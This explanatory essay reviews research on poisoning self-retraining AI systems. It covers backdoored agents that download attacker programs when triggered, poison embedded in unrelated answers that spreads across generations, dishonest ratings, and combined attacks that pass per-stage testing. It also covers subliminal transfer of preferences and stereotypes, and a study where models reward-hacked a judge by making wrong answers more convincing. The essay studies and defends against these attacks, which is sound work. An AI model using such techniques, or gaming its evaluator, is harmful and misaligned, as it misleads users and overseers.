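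In the newest experiments, by Hu and colleagues, agents learned to respond to a trigger by running a command that would download and start a program of the attacker's choice. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was ordinary text that a user's own request might contain, but on only 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would find it. For the smaller models, the attack succeeded on 51.9% and 13.1% of prompts with the ordinary text. Some attacks on the largest model still worked when the poison was about 500,000 tokens, or 0.0005% of the training text.

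These figures are less alarming than they look, because a prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. If each attempt has an 8% chance of producing it, the prompt has a 93% chance of counting as a success. This measure makes sense for an attacker who needs to break into a computer only once, but for a false claim about a politician, the share of answers that contain the claim matters more.

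Still, two of the experiment's findings are relevant to harmful associations. First, documents that plainly stated the link between trigger and command mostly worked better than sample conversations that demonstrated it, and a web page about a bribe is also a plain statement. Second, the backdoor rarely showed before post-training, because the model hadn't yet learned the format of an agent's conversations. The attack success rate jumped after clean fine-tuning taught it that format, so a developer who tests only the pretrained model could miss a planted behaviour that appears later.

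Meta trains each version of its character model from the same base model, which limits what one version can pass to the next. But if the base model contained a planted association that survives fine-tuning, every version would start with it, even if no conversation in the fine-tuning data mentioned the subject.

### Why ordinary poison rarely reaches the next generation

A planted claim that survives post-training can spread through synthetic data only if it appears in the model's output. Liang and colleagues tested this with three kinds of ordinary data poisoning. Sentiment steering was meant to change how a model writes about Donald Trump. Knowledge injection trained it to give the mathematical constant *e* as about 3.14 instead of 2.72. Biased recommendation made it name OpenAI as the best technology company. The researchers describe the Trump case as steering towards positive comments,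 but the planted sentences they list disparage him, so it is closer to a harmful association than their description suggests.

They fine-tuned Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 5,000 examples, 100 of which (2%) were poisoned. They then had it answer questions it had not trained on, taken from the same datasets. The same developer could train the poisoned model and then use its answers to train the next one, so the set-up is a single round of a self-retraining loop.

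Ordinary poisoning put the planted content into 0% to 1.1% of the answers, and into at most 0.22% in five of six cases. The main reason seems to be that at most 0.24% of the questions in common training sets are about a poisoned topic. Adding more poison would not raise that share, and the researchers conclude that even an attacker who controlled 40% of the training data would gain little. The 1.1% was for the false value of *e*. It exceeds the share of relevant questions, so the false value probably also appeared in a few answers on other subjects.

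The poisoned model itself can still do harm. The model with the false value of *e* gave the wrong answer in 84% or 100% of tests, depending on the form of the poison.

### Planted text inside unrelated answers

Liang and colleagues designed the Virus Infection Attack to avoid this obstacle. In ordinary poisoning, the planted claim is a separate training example, so the model links it to questions about that subject. The new attack puts the claim inside answers about other subjects, such as a sentence disparaging Trump in a travel plan for Africa. The model learns to put the claim into answers in general, so its answer to a harmless question about holidays can become a new poisoned training example.

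The next table gives the range of results for several versions of the attack. The last three rows are backdoors, which the researchers tested in a separate set of 4,000 examples, also with 2% poison.

| Target behaviour | Infection rate, ordinary poisoning | Infection rate, embedded text | Attack success rate, embedded text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparaging Trump | 0–0.2% | 1.3–86% | 27–78% |
| False value of *e* | 0.2–1.1% | 0.2–62% | 89–100% |
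| Recommending OpenAI | 0.02–0.06% | 0.4–88% | 0–95% |
| Complying with harmful requests | 0–0.1% | 22–67% | 86–93% |
| Responding negatively | 0–0.5% | 53–66% | 19–64% |
| Refusing to answer | 0–0.4% | 26–64% | 28–58% |

For the first three behaviours, the researchers tried seven versions of the attack, giving 21 results. The infection rate was between 14% and 88% in 17 of them, and 1.3% or less in the other four. Embedding the claim therefore usually spreads it, but not always. Versions that blended the claim into the surrounding text spread it less in two of the three cases. Liang and colleagues found that the blended text was harder for their detector to spot, so an attacker may have to choose between hiding the claim and spreading it.

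It's surprising that 2% poison can lead to an infection rate of 88%, because a model that exactly reproduced the statistics of its training data would put the claim into only 2% of its answers. The researchers' mathematical analysis partly explains the difference. A genuine answer can continue in many different ways, each of them unlikely, whereas the planted text is always nearly the same. The model can therefore learn to treat the planted text as one of the most likely continuations in many places.

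Embedding the poison often helped it spread but weakened the attack on generation 0. In the tests with negative responses and refusals, four of five existing backdoor methods succeeded at least 95% of the time without embedding, but only 18.5% to 64% of the time with it. However, the backdoor for harmful requests stayed almost as effective. Combining ordinary and embedded poison also kept both spread and success against generation 0 high in most of the backdoor tests, so a developer can't rely on this trade-off for protection.

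Liang and colleagues say that success also fell for recommendations, but their detailed results show the opposite. Ordinary poisoning made the model recommend OpenAI in at most 5% of tests, while six of the seven embedded versions did so in 63% to 95%. Small samples may partly explain such differences. All the success rates for recommendations and for the value of *e* are multiples of 1/19, which suggests that the researchers asked only 19 test questions. A single answer would then shift the result by about five percentage points. The infection rates are more reliable because they come from thousands of generated answers.

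The most relevant result for self-retraining is in the paper's appendix, where the researchers fine-tuned each generation on its predecessor's output for five generations. With ordinary poisoning, the attack success rate dropped sharply after the first generation, which had trained on the original poison, but with embedded text it stayed stable and sometimes rose. This is rare evidence that planted content can persist over several rounds of retraining, and it matches the infection rates in the single-round tests.

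In this experiment, the attacker put the embedded text directly into the sample answers for fine-tuning, which developers usually control. No one has tested whether scattered web pages could teach a model the same habit, or whether the habit would survive clean post-training. The appendix also describes training on model output alone, with no new human-written data and no one choosing between answers. If company staff reviewed an answer and found a remark about Trump in the middle of a travel plan, they would probably delete it.

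### An illustration: when poison grows or dies out

A simple calculation can illustrate what the infection rates would mean over several generations, though it is not a result from any of the experiments. It uses the reproduction number from epidemiology, where a disease spreads if each patient infects more than one other person on average.

Let $s_t$ be the share of generation $t$'s training data that contains the planted claim. Suppose that the share of the model's answers containing the claim is always $R$ times as large, and call $R$ the reproduction ratio. The developer then makes up the next training set from these answers and a fraction $m$ of fresh, clean data, so that

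$$s_{t+1}=R(1-m)\,s_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_t=[R(1-m)]^t\,s_0$$

The poisoned share of the training data grows only when $R(1-m)$ is greater than 1. If $R$ is 0.05 and the developer adds no fresh data, a poisoned share of 2% falls to 0.1% in the next generation and 0.005% in the one after. If half the data is fresh and clean, the share falls to 0.05% and then to about 0.001%.

The outcome is very different for embedded text. Dividing the infection rates that Liang and colleagues measured by the original 2% gives an $R$ for a single round.

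| Result | Infection rate | $R$ in one round | Clean share needed to stop growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poison, recommending OpenAI | 0.06% | 0.03 | None |
| Ordinary poison, false value of *e* | 1.1% | 0.55 | None |
| Embedded text, low end of the common range | 14.5% | 7.2 | 86% |
| Embedded text, highest result | 87.8% | 44 | 98% |

The last column follows from the condition for growth, since the poison stops growing when $m$ reaches $1-1/R$. Keeping half the data human-written is a sensible precaution against model collapse, but it would not stop either of the embedded attacks at first.

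Several assumptions in this calculation are doubtful. $R$ can't stay at 44, because no more than 100% of the answers can contain the claim. Once half the training data is poisoned, $R$ can be 2 at most. The poisoned share would level off, and clean data would lower that level even where it couldn't eliminate the poison. The calculation also assumes the questions cover the same mix of topics in every generation, but a scandal or an election would change that mix. And it assumes every answer has the same chance of becoming training data, which is rarely true when users or staff choose the best ones.

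The fresh data may not be clean either. If the attacker's web pages stay online and a share $q$ of each new batch is poisoned, the equation gains a term:

$$s_{t+1}=R(1-m)\,s_t+mq$$

When $R(1-m)$ is below 1, the poisoned share now settles at $mq/(1-R(1-m))$ instead of falling to zero. With $R=0.05$, half the data fresh ($m=0.5$) and 0.1% of the fresh data poisoned ($q=0.001$), it settles at about 0.05%. Almost all of that comes from the newest web pages rather than the model's own answers, so for ordinary poison, removing the poisoned pages would reduce the share more than cleaning the model's output.

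A falling share also doesn't guarantee a falling effect. In a training set of 5 million examples, 0.005% is 250 examples, the same number of documents that planted the gibberish backdoor. That experiment involved a different behaviour and a different stage of training, so the match proves nothing about the bribe, but it does show why a developer should count poisoned examples as well as percentages. If the company continues to train the same model, the association can stay in the weights after it has disappeared from the data. $R$ also leaves out associations that pass from teacher to student through data in which nobody can see them.

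No one appears to have published a measurement of $R$ over several generations. Liang and colleagues measured infection rates for one generation and attack success rates for five, but an attack success rate can stay high while the number of infected examples rises or falls. Their five-generation results are consistent with an $R$ below 1 for ordinary poison and at least about 1 for embedded text. Measuring $R$ properly would require counting the infected answers in each generation before training the next.

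## Poisoning by choosing which outputs are kept

An attacker can poison a self-retraining loop without writing any of the training data, by rating the model's outputs dishonestly. Suppose a chatbot occasionally confuses a politician with someone else and says he took a bribe. Honest users tend to vote these answers down, but a group of his opponents can get them into the training data by voting them up.

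Users' choices shape public datasets too. The image generator Midjourney makes four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) points out that the public dataset JourneyDB contains only the pictures users enlarged.

### What honest users do to the loop

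Ferbach and colleagues worked out mathematically what happens when everyone chooses honestly. In their model, a user sees $K$ candidates, and each candidate $x$ has a weight $w(x)=e^{r(x)}$, where the reward $r(x)$ is higher for candidates that users like more. The user picks each candidate with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight of all $K$. If a good answer has weight 2 and a harmful one has weight 1, a user who sees one of each picks the good one two times out of three.

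If the model trains only on the picked outputs, their average weight rises in every generation, and it rises faster when the outputs differ more in how much users like them. Eventually only the outputs with the highest weight remain. However, selection can only make existing outputs more or less common. If generation 0 never produces an output, neither an attacker nor an honest user can introduce it by voting.

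The researchers tested this with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes, dogs and ships. In each of ten rounds, the generator made 50,000 pictures and the researchers kept 2,500 for retraining. When a simulated user preferred airplanes, the output collapsed to airplanes. In another test, the simulated user preferred the pictures that an image classifier recognized with the most confidence. The classes became more and more unequal even though nobody had favoured any of them, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Mixing in real pictures kept the classes roughly equal.

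### Adding malicious users

Wei and Zhang extended this model to include people who choose dishonestly. A fraction $\phi$ of choices comes from malicious users, who give each output a different weight, $\tilde w(x)$. The chance that candidate $x_k$ becomes training data is then

$$P(x_k)=(1-\phi)\,\frac{w(x_k)}{\sum_j w(x_j)}+\phi\,\frac{\tilde w(x_k)}{\sum_j \tilde w(x_j)}$$

When users choose among a very large number of candidates and the model learns only from their choices, Wei and Zhang show that each output's share changes by a simple rule:

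$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\left[(1-\phi)\,\frac{w(x)}{W_t}+\phi\,\frac{\tilde w(x)}{\tilde W_t}\right]$$

Here $W_t$ and $\tilde W_t$ are the average weights that honest and malicious users give to the outputs of generation $t$. An output becomes more common if the expression in brackets is greater than 1. Each group of users raises the expression if that group likes the output more than the average output.

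Wei and Zhang also derive upper and lower bounds on how satisfied honest users will be with the next generation. With very many candidates, the update rule gives an exact result:

$$W_{t+1}=W_t+(1-\phi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{W_t}+\phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,\tilde w)}{\tilde W_t}$$

The variance term is the improvement from honest choices, and it is never negative. The covariance term is positive if malicious users tend to favour what honest users like, in which case honest users become more satisfied with every generation despite the attack. It is negative if malicious users tend to favour what honest users dislike. Satisfaction then falls once the damage outweighs the improvement from honest choices, so Wei and Zhang can no longer guarantee that the model will converge to what users want.

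### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the rule. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are harmful. Honest users prefer good answers to harmful ones by 2 to 1, malicious users prefer harmful answers by 20 to 1, and malicious users make 20% of the choices. Good answers then have an honest weight of 2 and a malicious weight of 1, while harmful answers have weights of 1 and 20. The average weights are $W_0=0.9\times2+0.1\times1=1.9$ and $\tilde W_0=0.9\times1+0.1\times20=2.9$. The harmful share in the next generation is

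$$0.1\times\left[0.8\times\frac{1}{1.9}+0.2\times\frac{20}{2.9}\right]\approx0.18$$

| Generation | Harmful share, 20% malicious choices | Harmful share, no malicious choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 24% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 28% | 1.4% |
| Long run | 36% | 0% |

Honest users make four times as many choices as malicious users, but the harmful share still grows at first because honest users' preference is much milder. In the first round, the covariance term lowers the average honest weight by 0.118, while the variance term raises it by only 0.038. The harmful share stops growing at about 36% because a malicious user can add less by picking a harmful answer as such answers become more common.

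For a harmful answer that is still very rare, the average weights are close to 2 and 1, so its share grows if

$$(1-\phi)\times\tfrac12+\phi\times20>1$$

This requires $\phi$ to exceed $0.5/19.5$, or about 2.6%. Below that level the answer dies out even though some people are voting for it.

The 2.6% threshold applies only when users choose from a very large number of candidates. A malicious user can pick a rare answer only if it is among the candidates shown, and with fewer candidates it seldom is. Ferbach and colleagues' formula for a limited number of candidates gives much higher thresholds for the same preferences.

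| Candidates per choice | Malicious share needed for a rare harmful answer to grow |
|---|---|
| 2 | 27% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 10 | 7.4% |
| 100 | 3.1% |
| Very many | 2.6% |

In this model, a company that shows each user two answers is therefore much better protected than one that picks the best-rated answer from hundreds. But $\phi$ is a share of choices, not of people, so 1% of accounts can make about 20% of the choices if they vote 25 times as often as everyone else.

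### How a false claim can spread while users become happier

If an attacker who wants to plant a harmful association agrees with honest users about almost everything else, user satisfaction can rise while the false claim spreads. Suppose that 50% of the answers are clear, 49% are vague and 1% contain the bribery claim. Honest users give clear answers a weight of 2 and all others a weight of 1. Malicious users make 20% of the choices and use the same weights, except that they give the bribery claim a weight of 20.

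The covariance is positive at the start because both groups like clear answers. After one round, the average honest weight rises from 1.50 to 1.65, but the share of answers with the bribery claim nearly triples, to 2.9%. After two rounds, the average is 1.75 and the share is 6.7%. A company that monitored only users' ratings would think its model was improving.

Wei and Zhang designed their condition for a different attacker, a rival company that wants to make a competitor's model generally unpopular. The covariance across all outputs is not enough for a harmful association, so a developer needs to apply the update rule to the claim itself.

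### The image experiments

Wei and Zhang tested their theory by retraining an image generator over many rounds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Simulated users preferred the classes in a fixed order. For CIFAR-10, airplanes came first, cars second and trucks last. In each round the generator made 50,000 images, and a reward model chose 25,000 of them for retraining. The reward model had learned these preferences from comparisons between pairs of images, and the attacker reversed the results of 20% of them.

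With honest comparisons, the generator made more and more airplanes. When the attacker reversed the comparisons that would do the most damage, the generator mostly made images from the least popular classes, such as horses and ships, and the average reward kept falling. The same happened with CIFAR-100. Image quality did not noticeably decline, so a check for blurred or distorted pictures would have missed the attack.

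Reversing the same number of comparisons at random had a much less predictable effect. In one run the average reward rose slightly and then fluctuated, in another it rose in the later rounds, and in a third it gradually fell. Random reversals resemble the mistakes of careless users, so these results suggest that the number of bad ratings matters less than whether they are all biased in the same direction.

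The equations describe a mixture of honest and malicious people who each choose outputs for themselves. In the experiments, however, the reversed comparisons corrupted a single reward model, which then chose all the training images. A minority of bad comparisons could therefore make the whole selection go against honest users' preferences. Companies that use reward models, as Meta does for its AI characters, are closer to the experiments than to the equations.

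Wei and Zhang also compared several attack methods over one round on CIFAR-10, with a reward that ran from 10 for an airplane down to 1 for a truck. A generator that made every class equally often would score 5.5. The average reward was 6.36 with honest comparisons and between 5.47 and 5.65 under attack, so one round of attack mostly cancelled the improvement that honest users would have brought. Pushing the generator clearly towards what those users disliked took further rounds, so experiments that stop after one round can underestimate this kind of poisoning.

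### Why real data only partly helps

Adding real images to the training set brought the attacked generator's output closer to the mix of classes in the real data, but not to the mix that users preferred. This is a failure if the goal is to please users, but a company that mainly fears slander would benefit considerably if a model's output returned to the proportions of clean, human-written data.

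In the worked example, too, adding clean real data reduces the harm without eliminating it. If half of each training set is real data with no harmful answers, the share of harmful answers settles at about 8% instead of 36%. More than 77% of the training set would have to be clean for a rare harmful answer to die out, whereas it would have died out without any real data if all users had been honest.

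Wei and Zhang's mathematical result on real data is weaker than their experiment. It gives a lower bound on the average honest weight, and this bound falls below the level of the real data when the covariance is negative. The result then doesn't guarantee that the loop improves on real data, but it doesn't prove that the loop gets worse.

They acknowledge several other limits. Their theory assumes that every round of training finds the best possible model, which real training may not do. Their experiments assume the attacker knows the rate at which its choices reach the training set, which a real attacker might not. They also say that how well each attack works may depend heavily on the context. Most importantly for harmful associations, the experiments changed how often a generator drew horses or airplanes but did not try to link two things within one picture.

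### When users' tastes follow the model

Both theories assume that honest users' tastes stay fixed. Wei, Xie and colleagues drop this assumption in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026). They cite experiments in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's opinions on the subject they wrote about. In their model, each retraining changes the outputs, and users' preferences then drift towards the retrained model's average output.

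Without real data, retraining on the outputs users choose can produce an effect called "winner lock-in". An output that starts with a large enough advantage becomes more common, users get used to it and choose it more often, and it eventually replaces all the others. Many different outputs could win, depending on the starting conditions. With enough real data in every round, however, the system ends in the same state wherever it started.

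The researchers did not model malicious users, but their result suggests how long an attack might need to last. In a loop without real data, malicious voters might only have to give a claim an early advantage, and honest users would then unknowingly keep the claim going. With enough clean real data, the effect of a temporary attack should fade after the voters leave. The theory assumes that outputs fall into a small number of categories with the same audience, so it can't predict whether people would come to like a false claim about a politician, which some would presumably check.

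### Planting facts with thumbs up and thumbs down

Selection can't create a new output, but users can prompt a chatbot to make claims it would never make by itself. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker with no more access than any other user. The attacker prompts the model so that it is about as likely to give a false statement as a true one, then rates the false statement positively and the true one negatively. The model's own answer, containing the claim supplied in the prompt, ends up in the training data.

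Getting the models to make the false statement was easy. Two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr, made it 47% and 68% of the time. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 made it in 43% of trials, although the researchers could not train GPT-5 on the ratings.

The researchers then trained Zephyr on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker. Their main training method, KTO, learns from single positive or negative ratings, like those from a chatbot's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. After training, they asked the model about the planted content without using the attacker's prompt.

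| Planted content | Chosen in a question with two options | Written in answer to an open question |
|---|---|---|
| A fictional animal is real | 51% or 65%, up from 5% | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No clear effect |
| Insecure program code | 53% | 60% |

The two figures for the fictional animal come from two versions of the attack. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

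The two-option results are weaker than they look, because a model that guessed at random would choose the planted option half the time. A score of 51% may only mean that the model had become unsure whether the animal exists. The 81% for false news is more convincing. On open questions, which are closer to how people use chatbots, the model did not adopt the false facts even when the attacker supplied 2,000 of 5,000 ratings. When the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 ratings, the false claim appeared in 16% of the answers.

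Insecure code was easier to plant. Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback strengthens a model's existing behavior more easily than it overturns facts the model has learned. If they are right, a chatbot that sometimes confuses the politician with a convicted namesake would be an easier target than one that has never connected him with a crime.

Adding honest ratings did little to weaken the attack. With 10,000 honest ratings and only 100 from the attacker, the model still chose the false news in 73% of two-option questions. The researchers attribute this to the honest ratings being mostly about other subjects, so they did not counter the false claim. The same reasoning matters for $\phi$, because malicious users may make 1% of all choices on a platform but almost every choice about an obscure councillor.

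Hillel and colleagues say the attack works about as well with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of training on pairs of answers. But their figures for the fictional animal are much lower, at 11% in questions with two options and 5% in open questions. Other limits they mention are the small range of planted content and the use of open models, since commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders can't test.

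The experiment covers a single round, with each model trained once on the poisoned ratings. Answers to the open-ended questions are a better guide to later rounds than the multiple-choice answers, because the next generation would learn from text the model writes. If the false claim appears in few or none of those open-ended answers, the attacker would probably have to keep prompting and voting in every round.

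### Poisoned preference labels

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also shows the gap between choosing outputs and writing them. Researchers trained the language models Pythia and Qwen with DPO on pairs of answers. In 10% of the pairs, the preferred answer expressed a negative view of AI, while the rejected answer gave similar information without that view. This tests slanted tone, which is closer to a harmful association than insecure code is.

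After one pass through the data, Pythia favoured the slanted answer in 98.7% of the poisoned training pairs, up from 6.5%, and Qwen in 99.6%, up from 1.3%. The attack success rate on new questions also rose, but much less. The researchers suggest that DPO teaches a model to rank one answer above another without necessarily making it likely to write the higher-ranked one. A developer can therefore detect poison that rarely appears in a model's normal output by checking which of the given answers the model favours. Like the feedback experiment, this one ran for a single round.

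Poisoned preferences can be more effective when an attacker has already planted a backdoor in the model. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned both main stages of post-training. They first fine-tuned four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on sample answers that taught them to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. They then trained the models on human preferences, some of which they had reversed for prompts that contained the trigger.

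Clean preference training reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero, so the backdoor appeared to be gone. But with the smallest model, after the researchers had poisoned 0.5% of the examples that teach the model to refuse (about 22 of 4,500), reversing 1% of the preferences raised the rate to nearly 100%. Without the earlier poison, they had to reverse 2% to reach 100%.

The combination mattered even more with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a separate reward model. Reversing 5% of the reward model's preferences had no meaningful effect by itself, and neither did poisoned sample answers followed by clean training, but the two attacks together activated the backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion", because a developer who tests each stage separately would conclude that both attacks are harmless.

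Planted documents and dishonest votes could complement each other in the same way in a self-retraining loop. The documents would make the model mention the bribe occasionally, and the votes would then make those answers more common. This is an inference from the experiment, which covered successive stages in training one model and did not have the model generate data for a successor.

### When a model does the choosing

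A company can avoid dishonest users by letting a model judge the answers, but a model can also choose badly. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems without letting them reason at length, and rewarded each model according to its own judgment of its answers. The models learned to make wrong answers more convincing, so the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94% while the share that were correct stayed at 20%.

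Stronger judges did not solve the problem. Even when three judges from different model families had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers that the training had produced. Nobody attacked these models, and their errors were arithmetic mistakes rather than damaging falsehoods about people. But a judge that rewards answers for sounding right would, even without fake accounts, give a well-written false claim the same advantage that malicious voters give it.

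Repeated preference training could carry such errors forward. In iterative DPO, each version of a model generates candidate answers, and preferences between them are used to train the next version. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), which proposes a way to make this process more stable, says that later rounds can inherit and amplify wrong preferences. It is about accidental noise, such as inconsistent labels. Experiments on image generators have measured the effects of deliberately dishonest ratings over several generations, but nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment on a language model.

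## Associations passed on by data that never mentions them

Users and staff can reject an answer about a bribe only if the answer mentions the bribe. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a model can also pass on a preference through text unrelated to that preference. Such data has an infection rate of zero, so counting poisoned examples would not reveal the problem.

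### A preference carried by numbers

Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference, such as a love of owls, and asked it to continue short sequences of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student, which started from the same base model as the teacher, often acquired the teacher's preference even though the fine-tuning data never mentioned it.

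The effect can be large. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 and 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal between 3% and 87% of the time, depending on the training method. Students in such experiments also mention the animal when answering everyday requests, such as a request for a short story.

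Two of the original controls narrow down the cause. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) note in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that shuffling the numbers across the teacher's replies sharply reduced the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, so the student had learned more than which numbers the teacher preferred. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) note in *Phantom Transfer* that the effect fell to nearly zero when a Qwen model trained on data from GPT-4o, so the numbers did not contain a message that any model could pick up.

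The effect also occurs outside language models. Cloud and colleagues trained a small image classifier to imitate three extra outputs of its teacher, none of which stood for a digit. The student then recognized handwritten digits with over 50% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that begin with the same weights. Suppose a little training changes the teacher's weights by $\delta$, and the student then takes one small training step to make its outputs more like the teacher's. Under suitable conditions, as Tang and colleagues summarize the result, this step moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher's change. If training measures the difference between outputs by squared error, the reasoning fits on one line:

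$$\Delta\cdot\delta\;\approx\;\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\;\ge\;0$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in the student's weights and $\eta$ is the positive step size. The matrix $J$ describes how the outputs on the training inputs respond to each weight, so $J\delta$ is the gap between the teacher's and the student's outputs on those inputs. The product on the left is positive when the two changes point in broadly the same direction. A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. If $\delta$ was a small step that strengthened the teacher's preference for owls, the student's step will tend to do the same, even though the student only imitates numbers.

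If the student's weights differ from the teacher's, it needs different changes to imitate the same numbers, and there is no particular reason for those changes to affect its preference for owls.

The theorem guarantees much less than the experiments found. It covers a single small step and does not specify how far the student moves, while fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) argues from an experiment with handwritten digits that the gradient alignment lasts over many steps and produces the effect.

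The theorem also concerns a teacher with altered weights, but in many experiments the teacher's weights are unchanged and an instruction gives it the preference. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that, in two open models, the instruction had nearly the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the model's internal activations, and that the student learned a vector aligned with that one. This partly closes the gap between the theorem and the experiments, because adding a fixed vector is much more like changing the weights than giving an instruction is.

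Researchers still disagree about how numbers carry the signal. Feng and colleagues review two earlier proposals. Zur and colleagues (2025) propose that making a word such as "owl" more likely also makes certain unrelated numbers more likely. Schrodi and colleagues (2026) trace the effect to the rare points in a sequence where teachers with different preferences would continue it differently. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that adding random noise to the weights strengthened the data's effect, which suggests that the signal depends partly on accidental features of a particular model.

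Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in the small language model Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, so frequencies alone explain much more of the transfer in Pythia than in OLMo.

### Replications and failures to replicate

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced the effect for more animals than the original experiments with open models had, but found it fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model with less computing power by freezing its weights and training a small addition, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. The effect was strongest at a middle rank and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They never saw it in Llama 3.1. They concluded that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA.

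Feng and colleagues dispute this conclusion. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned it separately for each rank, the lowest ranks showed the strongest transfer. Training all the weights had little effect with 25,800 sequences but transferred the preference strongly with 500,000. Repeating 10,000 sequences up to 40 times worked less well than adding new ones.

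Tang and colleagues also saw transfer when they trained all of Pythia's weights, which means transfer evidently doesn't require LoRA. However, Feng and colleagues reported each result at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, so 87% is closer to an upper limit than to what an ordinary developer should expect.

How often the association appears also depends on the system prompt (a standing instruction placed before each conversation). Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt that identified the Qwen model as ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the Qwen model named the wolf 97.9% of the time at one LoRA rank. It did so 13.0% of the time without any prompt and 0.9% of the time with Qwen's usual prompt, compared with 8.9% before training.

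Part of this drop may come from how the researchers measured the preference. Feng and colleagues found that many student models answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal, yet mentioned the animal they had learned to prefer in everyday answers. Direct questions alone could therefore miss a preference that is still there.

### Stereotypes carried by stories and code

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, tested whether harmless-looking text could carry harmful stereotypes about social groups. The main stereotypes they tested linked Muslims with danger, poor people with laziness, Black people with athletic ability rather than intelligence, and men with leadership. A biased teacher model wrote stories, computer code and solutions to mathematics problems. The training data passed checks for explicit and indirect references to the groups.

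The researchers fine-tuned three students: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and Mistral and OLMo 2 with 7 billion each. They tested them on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, using questions that don't give enough information to answer. One question asks who is likely to have planted a bomb, and the correct choice is "unknown". The bias score is the model's tendency to choose stereotyped answers, multiplied by its error rate and by 100. The table gives the increase in this score over the original model.

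| Stereotype | Llama, stories | Mistral, stories | OLMo, stories | Llama, code | Mistral, code | OLMo, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims and danger | 46.3 | 35.4 | 26.8 | 17.1 | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| Poor people and laziness | 21.9 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 17.0 | 4.1 | 5.9 |
| Black people and athletics | 16.6 | 14.5 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| Men and leadership | 16.0 | 20.6 | 22.3 | 18.8 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

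Stories passed on every stereotype, but the evidence for code is weaker. Several of the results for code are small, and chance alone could produce a small positive figure because each figure is the highest the researchers saw at any stage of training. Mathematics had no meaningful effect, and its largest increase was 2.5. Cho and colleagues think a signal can appear only where the text has room to vary, and a story has much more room than the solution to an equation.

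The student models also expressed the stereotypes in open-ended answers. For Llama, the share of these answers that another model judged to be biased started at about 20% for each topic and rose by 26 percentage points for religion, 50 for race and 62 for poverty.

The effect was usually specific to the targeted group. Llama's score for Muslims rose by 31.7 midway through training, while its average for other religious groups fell by 3.0. Its score for men rose by 16.0, but its average for other genders also rose by 8.4, so part of that increase was a general loss of caution.

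Further controls with Llama help separate the causes. The teacher differed from an ordinary model in that it held the stereotype and was less safe in general.

| Teacher that wrote the stories | Average change in bias score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +0.9 |
| Less safe, without the stereotype | +4.7 |
| With the stereotype, otherwise ordinary | −3.4 |
| Less safe, with the stereotype | +21.6 |

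Cho and colleagues attribute about 78% of the effect to the stereotype and the rest to the teacher's general lack of safety. But a teacher that apparently had only the stereotype made its students slightly less biased, so it's more accurate to say the attack needed both. A company's own chatbot would pass on the stereotype poorly if its safety training were intact, so the greater risk is a compromised teacher from outside the company.

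The researchers also tried to plant reversed stereotypes, such as a link between Muslims and safety, but these changed the open answers by only 2 to 5 percentage points. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning mainly strengthens associations a model learned in earlier training. If so, an invented bribery claim about an obscure councillor would be much harder to pass on this way than an old prejudice.

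Cho and colleagues say that the students' general abilities hardly changed, but their figures are hard to interpret. They report changes of 0.03 to 0.05 percentage points on MBPP, a programming test with fewer than 1,000 problems. That is less than one problem, which makes sense only if they averaged several attempts. If the figures are fractions rather than percentage points, the students lost up to 12 percentage points on one of the three tests, which a developer would probably notice.

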